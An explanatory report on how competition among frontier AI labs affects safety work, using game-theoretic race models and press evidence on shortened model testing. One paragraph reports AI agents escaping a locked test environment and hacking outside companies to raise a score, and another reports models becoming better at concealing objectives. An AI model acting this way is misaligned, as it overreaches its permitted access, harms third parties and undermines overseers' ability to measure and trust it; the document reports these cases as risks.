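# Competition between frontier AI labs: its effect on safety work, and when rivals cooperate or merge

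## What is the race between AI labs, and what safety work could it squeeze?

The race between AI labs is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These companies are called frontier labs because they train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They sell similar products and need the same chips and the same few thousand specialists, so each watches how fast the others move. Many people, including some lab employees, worry that this pressure leaves too little time and money to make sure new models are safe. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for an international means of slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone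 under "intense competitive pressure".

### Who is racing

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train large models. In China, dozens of firms have this ability, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained without Nvidia chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. An agreement among the three leaders would therefore leave out many companies that might catch up.

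The leading labs' models are close in ability. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI level on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. On the website Arena, people vote between anonymous answers from two models. In its ranking for the third week of November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Google model came first with 1,527 points, a Meta model fourth, Anthropic's newest model seventh, and the best Chinese model 22nd with 1,488. On the usual formula for such scores, that 39-point gap means voters prefer the Google model to the Chinese one only about 56% of the time. The votes measure taste more than skill at hard tasks, where gaps may be wider.

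### What being first brings

The most visible reward is revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025 and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the true gap is smaller. Every other company that only develops models was below $1 billion. You and Bye link the surge to coding agents, which became good enough for wide use around the time of an Anthropic release in late 2025.

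Anthropic raised $81.34 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, a record according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. OpenAI had reportedly just raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). The two labs have already promised much of this money to suppliers of computing power. Parekh counts commitments of about $895 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI. With commitments this large, delaying the release of a finished model for another month of tests is expensive.

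A lead also helps a lab get scarce inputs before its rivals do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, lists hardware, data and research talent. A lead probably brings influence over the rules too, because officials who must respond to a new capability will start from what the first lab to reach it tells them. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for almost two decades. According to Axios, that disclosure helped push the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

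It is less clear how long first place lasts. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that customers who have built a lab's tools into their own systems are slow to leave. Other customers switch quickly. Asplund, in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, describes developers going back to OpenAI when heavy demand made Anthropic's service worse. Askell and colleagues concede that in many industries the second entrant does better, since it can copy the first one's research and learn from its mistakes. They add that a race can cause trouble without a finishing line. If the leaders are close and each wants to stay ahead, the pressure to hurry continues from one model to the next.

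### What a safety process contains

A lab's safety process covers testing, safeguards, security, review and reporting, both before and after the lab uses or releases a model. Most labs tie this work to a safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do when they find them. The table shows the kind of burden each part places on a lab, the size of which varies a great deal from model to model.

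| Part | What the lab does | What it mainly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measures whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could do AI research by itself | Calendar time, computing power for repeated attempts, specialists in biology and security |
| Alignment tests | Stages situations in which the model might deceive, sabotage or exceed its instructions | Researchers' time, computing power |
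| Attacks by hired testers ("red-teaming") | Pays people to trick the model into forbidden behaviour | Calendar time with a nearly finished model, fees |
| Outside evaluation | Lets an independent body test the model or check the lab's own work | Calendar time, staff to support the visitors, some loss of secrecy |
| Safeguards | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and filters what goes in and out | Computing power on every request, slower answers, refusals of harmless requests |
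| Security | Protects the model from thieves and keeps test versions locked in | Staff, slower work for the lab's own researchers |
| Internal review | Compares the results with the safety framework and decides whether to go ahead | Senior people's attention, calendar time, sometimes the launch date |
| System card | Publishes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards | Staff time, information that rivals and critics can use |

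Outsiders notice the calendar time that safety work takes, because release dates are public. Several of these steps need a nearly finished model, so they come last and are cut short or dropped if training runs late while the launch date stays fixed. But a lab can also cut back on safety work without moving any date, for example by using less computing power for tests. A model that manages some dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average will fail 20 attempts in a row about 90% of the time, but 500 in a row only about 8% of the time. If a lab cuts the number of attempts from 500 to 20 to free chips for customers, it will usually report that such a model lacks the ability. A lab can just as easily move staff off safety work or loosen a filter, which annoys fewer customers but lets more harmful material through.

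Risks can also arise before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an in-house safety test on cybersecurity, its own agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode forced the company to pause training, Axios reported.

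Even a lab that holds its testing budget steady may already be getting less safety from it as its models improve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

### Harm that falls on other people

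Ordinary companies also race each other, yet most do not sell lethal products. Askell and colleagues give the example of the drug industry, where getting a medicine to market early is very profitable, but regulators, courts and customers penalize carelessness enough to limit it. These pressures work less well when there is an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others and that the party does not count. In their example, a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. The buyer may pay more for good brakes, but pedestrians have no say in the sale.

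A serious AI accident could harm many bystanders. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the harm might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a lab that cared only about profit would ignore any harm beyond that amount. Labs do have other motives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct. But the company decides how to strike that balance, and its rivals' choices also influence the decision.

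### Careful or fast: two games

A simple model with invented numbers shows how rivals can end up with less safety than any of them wants. Two labs, A and B, share a market worth 10, and each chooses to be "careful" or "fast". If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one goes fast, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Going fast also risks an accident that would hurt both labs, through lawsuits, new laws or worse, and the risk is the same whether one lab goes fast or both do. In the first table, this risk lowers each lab's payoff by 3.

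| Accident risk costs each lab 3 | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 6 |
| **A fast** | A 6, B −2 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (6 against 5) or fast (2 against −2). The same is true for B, so both go fast and finish with 2, when they could have had 5 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other, whatever the other does. "Both fast" is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

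Now let the accident risk cost each lab 6 and leave everything else as it was.

| Accident risk costs each lab 6 | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 5, B 5 | A −5, B 3 |
| **A fast** | A 3, B −5 | A −1, B −1 |

If B is careful, A prefers to be careful (5 against 3). If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast (−1 against −5), because being careful alone would lose it customers without preventing the accident. The game is now a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up. It has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast, and both labs prefer the first.

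How sure must a lab be of its rival? Care costs it 4 in market share whatever the rival does (5 in place of 9, or 1 in place of 5). Care removes the accident risk only if the rival is careful too. So if *p* is the probability that the rival is careful and *D* is the cost of the accident risk to the lab, care pays when

*p* × *D* > 4.

If *D* is 6, a lab should be careful once it is more than two-thirds sure that the other lab will be careful too. If *D* is 3, no degree of trust is enough, because the left side is only 3 even when *p* = 1.

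The two games therefore need different remedies. In the stag hunt, assurance is mostly enough. A lab that can watch its rival's tests, or hear from an inspector who has, may become more than two-thirds sure that the rival will be careful, and it then has no reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still gain by racing after learning that B is careful, so something has to punish the fast lab. A fine of 2 on going fast cuts A's reward for racing a careful rival from 6 to 4, which is below the 5 it gets if both are careful. That turns the game into a stag hunt, so assurance is still necessary. A fine of more than 4 makes care the better choice in every case. Askell and colleagues state the general rule that every change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold. They also point out that real labs meet repeatedly. The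 threat of retaliation can partly replace a fine, provided that the labs will meet again and each can tell what the other did.

Axios calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on *D*, which people at the labs disagree about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Someone who believes that and expects to be among the victims is in a stag hunt. A rival who expects only a few lawsuits is in a prisoner's dilemma and will go fast. The worried lab can predict this, so it will go fast too. Evidence that convinces the rival of the danger could then achieve more than any promise.

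Neither table includes the public. Suppose outsiders also lose 50 from the accident risk in the first table. If A switches from careful to fast while B stays careful, A gains 1, B loses 7 and outsiders lose 50. Even when both labs are careful, they take only as much care as is worthwhile for themselves.

### Forms of cooperation

Labs can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. The weakest form of cooperation is sharing information about attacks, accidents and test methods. This doesn't commit any lab to a pace of development, though it may bring the labs' estimates of the danger closer together. Joint testing goes further, because a lab that examines its rival's model, or accepts the same outside examiner, learns something about how careful the rival is. Common standards define what counts as careful. Without them, as Askell and colleagues note, it may be unclear whether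 a lab has kept or broken an agreement. Rivals often do such work through a consortium, a joint body that lets them share research, standards, inspection or patents while remaining separate companies.

Agreements to limit speed affect the race directly. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. These agreements are the most vulnerable to cheating and the closest to what competition law exists to prevent. The law stops companies from agreeing to end a price war, for example, even when they are trapped in it, because their customers benefit.

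In a joint project, labs pool staff and computing power to build one system. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a one-sided version called the stop-and-assist clause. In it, OpenAI committed to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and start helping it, if that project is close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

A merger is the strongest form of cooperation. A single owner of both labs in the first table would get a combined payoff of 10 if both were careful and 4 under any other combination, so it would choose care without any inspector or fine. But it would still not count the 50 that falls on outsiders, and if a third lab stayed out of the merger, the merged company would face a similar game with that lab.

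## Why would a race make a lab spend less on safety than it would like?

A lab usually trades safety against speed by degrees, deciding how many weeks to test an AI model and how much computing power to reserve for safety research. How much time and computing power it can spare depends partly on how close the next lab is. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, and in most of them a lab that takes the danger seriously still takes less care than it would like. The reason varies from model to model, and in one of them hurrying is sometimes the better policy.

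### How much safety a leader can afford

Much of the later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

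A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it may be low simply because coming first brings little advantage.

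Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up the lead, and let the leader choose safety *s*. The runner-up can accept defeat, in which case it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Or it can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must lower its own safety to just below *s* − lead, and since it then wins, its expected payoff is also just below *s* − lead. Undercutting therefore pays when

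*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at lead / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.25, its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. When *e* is 1, the leader can't keep its safety above 0.2. If it tried 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3 and get a payoff of almost 0.3, while losing would bring it nothing. The leader would then have to cut its own safety. The cuts stop at 0.2, where the runner-up could win only by giving up safety completely and causing a certain disaster. So the most capable team always wins in this model, but it still gives up some safety to deter the runner-up.

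Sharing the prize would lower enmity. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, under which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half, and each regards the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to 62.5% of its previous level under their formula. In the example with *e* at 1, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. But the clause works only if the firms believe that the winner will pay, and a company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to avoid paying.

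### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk of disaster when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with enmity set at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
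| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety will change the result, while a close runner-up with full information knows exactly how much safety it must cut to win. It is less clear whether teams should reveal their capabilities to each other. In the table, revealing everything is safer than each team knowing only its own capability, except at maximum enmity, where secrecy is at least as safe.

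Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows, but it can lower the risk when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Real labs are probably somewhere between the last two rows. Public rankings show how their released models compare, but each lab can only guess at what the others have not released.

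### Two reasons to hurry

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a single decision with a single moment of danger, whereas in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the danger builds up month by month. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

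Each month of takeoff has a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. More capable models and faster progress raise this rate, and safety knowledge lowers it. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore makes the labs safer, up to a point, and a lab will accept another month of delay if it reduces total hazard enough. Gan uses the term "hurdle" for the smallest reduction the lab will accept.

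If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percentage points of hazard per month. That is what the labs lose by receiving their profits a month later, and the prize plays no part, since one of them will win it at any pace. Two things raise the hurdle when each lab decides for itself. One is the hazard externality. A lab's speed endangers all three labs, but the lab counts only the danger to its own stake, which is a third of the total. This triples the hurdle to 0.75 points. The other is the contest for the prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55% instead of 33%. For *N* labs, the hurdle in a race is

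*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* measures how strongly a head start affects the odds (7.5% a month), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). For three labs this gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 points, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The next table shows what happens in the model without one or both of these forces.

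| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan does not report the 37-month figure, but it follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates. A lab that spends 0.06% of its computing power on research can still finish, because total computing power doubles every six months. For the same reason, cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing power adds only about four months. If the common rule also made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

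The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 5.8%. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, and the prize is the largest of those gains.

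### How far to trust the numbers

The top row of that table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strongly labs would have to care about a head start to race at this speed, but not whether they will.

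The answer depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If it is below about 11.8%, the calibration fails, because the labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but 75% is very far above 10%.

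The calibration also fails when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by finishing early. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as possible than to match them.

Slowing down also makes sense only if the labs learn something by waiting. If safety research produced no knowledge, a longer takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and labs would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. The labs in the model also pick one pace and keep it, while the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any moment. The common rule serves the labs' joint profit and leaves out losses to the public, so society might well prefer a different pace.

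### More labs, open research and a lab that slows down alone

When Gan's model has two labs instead of three, they spend 11% of their computing power on research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four or five labs, they spend the maximum of 95% and the probability is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab also brings its own hazard, labs may each go somewhat slower when there are more of them, but the total risk still rose with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

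Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When the same pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the resulting AI is more dangerous. They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

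Suppose, for illustration, that a safe success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, while a disaster, which has a 60% chance of happening, is worth −8 to each firm. Winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8 on average. Losing is worth −4.8, because the disaster also harms the loser. Both firms would prefer that nobody build the system, an outcome worth 0 to each. But if the other firm is going to build it, each would rather be first. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while they spend billions on development.

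In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always ends the race sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make the result safer, because firms put part of them into safety. Above it, they make the result more dangerous. A tax on computing power could therefore make the result less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

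The models differ on how much one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. According to UChicago Harris, if a company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down, but not by much. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. A lab's promise to go slowly is also hard to believe, because the lab would gain by breaking it.

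Complete openness works much better in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring every lab's arrival forward and raise the danger for all of them in the same proportion. The labs would then voluntarily choose the slow pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, but they consider information about how capable a rival is, which doesn't help a team catch up the way the rival's research findings would. Real publication falls short of the ideal, as Gan acknowledges. Labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

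### When going fast is better for the racers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models firms that copy whichever others are doing well, rather than calculating their best move. A firm that skips precautions saves their cost and moves faster by a factor *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two careful firms share the prize at normal speed. Two careless firms share it *s* times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. The pair therefore does better by being careful if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

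*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

If skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the threshold is 33%. Below that level of risk, both firms gain from hurrying, and a rule that slowed them down would leave them worse off.

But a careless firm that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, and other firms notice. Averaged over careful and careless opponents, being careful does better and spreads only if the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the example. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the firms end up careless even though they would all do better by being careful. With five teams, the dilemma extends up to a risk of 94%, because one careless team can take the prize from the other four.

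In a long race, regular income matters more than the distant prize, and firms can become too careful. In Han and colleagues' model, a firm can start carefully and then copy its rival's previous move. With the model's costs and benefits, and with no inspections, the formulas imply that this strategy beats constant carelessness once the risk of a setback exceeds 25%. But the firms as a group gain from care only when the risk exceeds 50%. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues think regulators should encourage risk-taking.

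That advice depends on defining welfare as the average payoff of the firms in the race. Bystanders do not appear in the model, even in the version where a setback spreads from the careless firm to its rivals. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model because the worst outcome is that developers lose their winnings. If outsiders could also lose something, the threshold would be lower, and close to zero for a catastrophe that killed many people.

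The dilemma also shrinks if a few firms have far more connections than the rest, as Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Careful behaviour can then spread from those few firms to others. This pattern may fit the thousands of companies that build products with AI, but the leading labs are closer to the original model because they are few and all compete directly with one another.

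### Does safety work slow a lab down?

Models of AI races often assume that safety work slows a lab down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Careful firms also move more slowly in Han's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". The assumption fits tests that need a nearly finished AI model and delay its release. It fits less well with work such as training an AI model to follow instructions reliably, which makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell.

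In Gan's model, a lab can divert computing power from serving customers to safety work without cutting capability research. Racing instead harms safety by reducing the time available for that work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the general argument that labs that race pass through each level of capability sooner, so safety researchers have less time to study systems at that level before stronger ones arrive. A lab could therefore fall behind on safety even if it kept its whole safety budget.

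Making safety research more productive would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but racing labs would offset part of the reduction by going faster. In Gan's model, if each month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' old speed, but only to 66% after they sped up in response. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability to 53.6%, while capability research rises from half of the labs' computing power to three-quarters.

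### Is there a single prize?

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the objection that nobody could ever claim to have won the race, because AI systems will keep improving. The survey argues that this underestimates how much power human-level AI would give whoever had it first. The evidence so far is mixed. PitchBook's estimate of how quickly benchmark leads fade suggests that labs are competing for a series of small prizes, but their revenues show that even a temporary lead can be worth billions of dollars.

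In these models, how much a head start is worth matters more than whether any lab can win outright. Armstrong's model has a single winner, but low enmity can represent a small advantage from being first. In Gan's model, the contest can be more or less decisive. If it is half as decisive as in the baseline, the labs use 8% of their computing power on research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%, compared with the maximum research spending and a probability of 81% if it is twice as decisive.

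Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several reasons why releasing first might be worth a lot: customers are reluctant to switch, early users supply data that improves the product, and a better model helps its owner build the next one. In their model, the first of two firms to release gets a larger share of the market but not all of it, and that can be enough to make both release too early.

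### Does a disaster hit everyone?

Bova and colleagues note that Armstrong's model gives every team the same payoff of 0 after a disaster. This fits an extinction-level accident, or a lesser one after which governments ban the technology. Many harms are narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim, which is an externality whether or not the lab has rivals.

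Labs can race even when a disaster would destroy them all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is. If a lab expects the same disaster whether it or its rival gets there first, the harm doesn't affect its choice, and only the prize matters. This conclusion depends on the lab believing that its own care makes no difference to the danger. In Gan's model, one lab out of three can lower the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so the harm does affect its choice.

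When the possible disasters are smaller, labs may wait for each other to release first. Choi and colleagues assume that a release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. Private testing is less conclusive. Because the firms use similar methods, each learns about its own system from its rival's release. If the technology is fairly likely to be safe, both firms may rush to release it. If the risk is greater, each may hold back and let the other test the technology on the public. If it is greater still, neither releases anything, which also maximizes their joint profit. A firm benefits from waiting only if it survives its rival's first mistake and can learn from it. Withdrawing a product can stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, but it doesn't help once thieves have copied the model.

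## Have labs cut safety testing because of their rivals?

In most of the models, a lab with close rivals takes less care than it would like. Testing that prediction against real labs requires evidence that a lab did less safety work and that its rivals were the reason. Labs have certainly hurried some tests and published some reports late, but the evidence that rivals caused this is much weaker. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is the only case in which journalists have linked rushed testing to a particular event at a competitor. Since then, labs have also held back several AI models, somewhat to their own disadvantage.

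### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major model that OpenAI tested under the safety framework it had adopted in 2023. According to a 2024 Washington Post investigation, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and testers compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

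OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a week. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, and had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. If the results were alarming, the fallback plan was to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

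Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. More than 70 outside experts helped to assess its risks, according to OpenAI. Outside testers had successive versions from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from published dates using an AI model and only spot-checked. The single week covered the tests for catastrophic risk, which were the main purpose of the new framework. OpenAI gave those tests less time than some of its staff wanted, although the staff expected GPT-4o to pass.

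Google probably influenced the date of GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI chose the timing to draw attention away from Google. Nobody has reported how long OpenAI would have tested the model if Google had had nothing to announce. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI three months before the launch, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, though a company can develop that habit without any competitors.

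### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. The newspaper had eight sources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* also mentions complaints that OpenAI sometimes tested less advanced versions than the ones it later released, and sometimes cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new one. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

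Eight people described the same change, which is fairly strong evidence that testers had less time. It is harder to judge how much less, because GPT-4 is an extreme case to compare against. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, seven months before its release, but did not publish how long each expert had access to the model.

The Financial Times linked the cuts to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and Musk's xAI. This link is plausible, and GPT-4's timing supports it a little, since much of its testing came before ChatGPT's success in late 2022 set off the commercial race. But testers are more likely to know how much time they have than why an executive chose a release date.

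OpenAI revised its safety framework within days of the report. According to AiNews, it planned to rely more on automated tests because it was updating models more often, though experts would still carry out some deeper studies. The new framework also let OpenAI loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change narrowed what the framework covers for every later model, regardless of how much time testers get.

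### Late and missing system cards

Three system cards were late or missing in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a card, and Fortune (2025) reported about two weeks later that there still wasn't one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson said the model had gone through "pre-release testing", and Google published a card later in April.

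OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month and published no card for it. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a machine-written wiki, lists the model as having no technical safety report. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

In each case the lab reported less or reported later, which doesn't show that it tested less. A late card still matters, because outsiders can't check the lab's work until the public is already using the model.

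Competition explains these gaps poorly, though it could make a lab reluctant to publish a card that rivals will also read. OpenAI published a card for another model, o3, within days of releasing GPT-4.1 without one, and its rivals were the same both times. The difference came from OpenAI's own view of which models need a card.

### How long outside testers get

In July 2026 some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The dates that labs and testers publish show a more mixed pattern. The table uses miclchen's compilation, which covers only models with a disclosed testing period. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio specializes in biological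 risks.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
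| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
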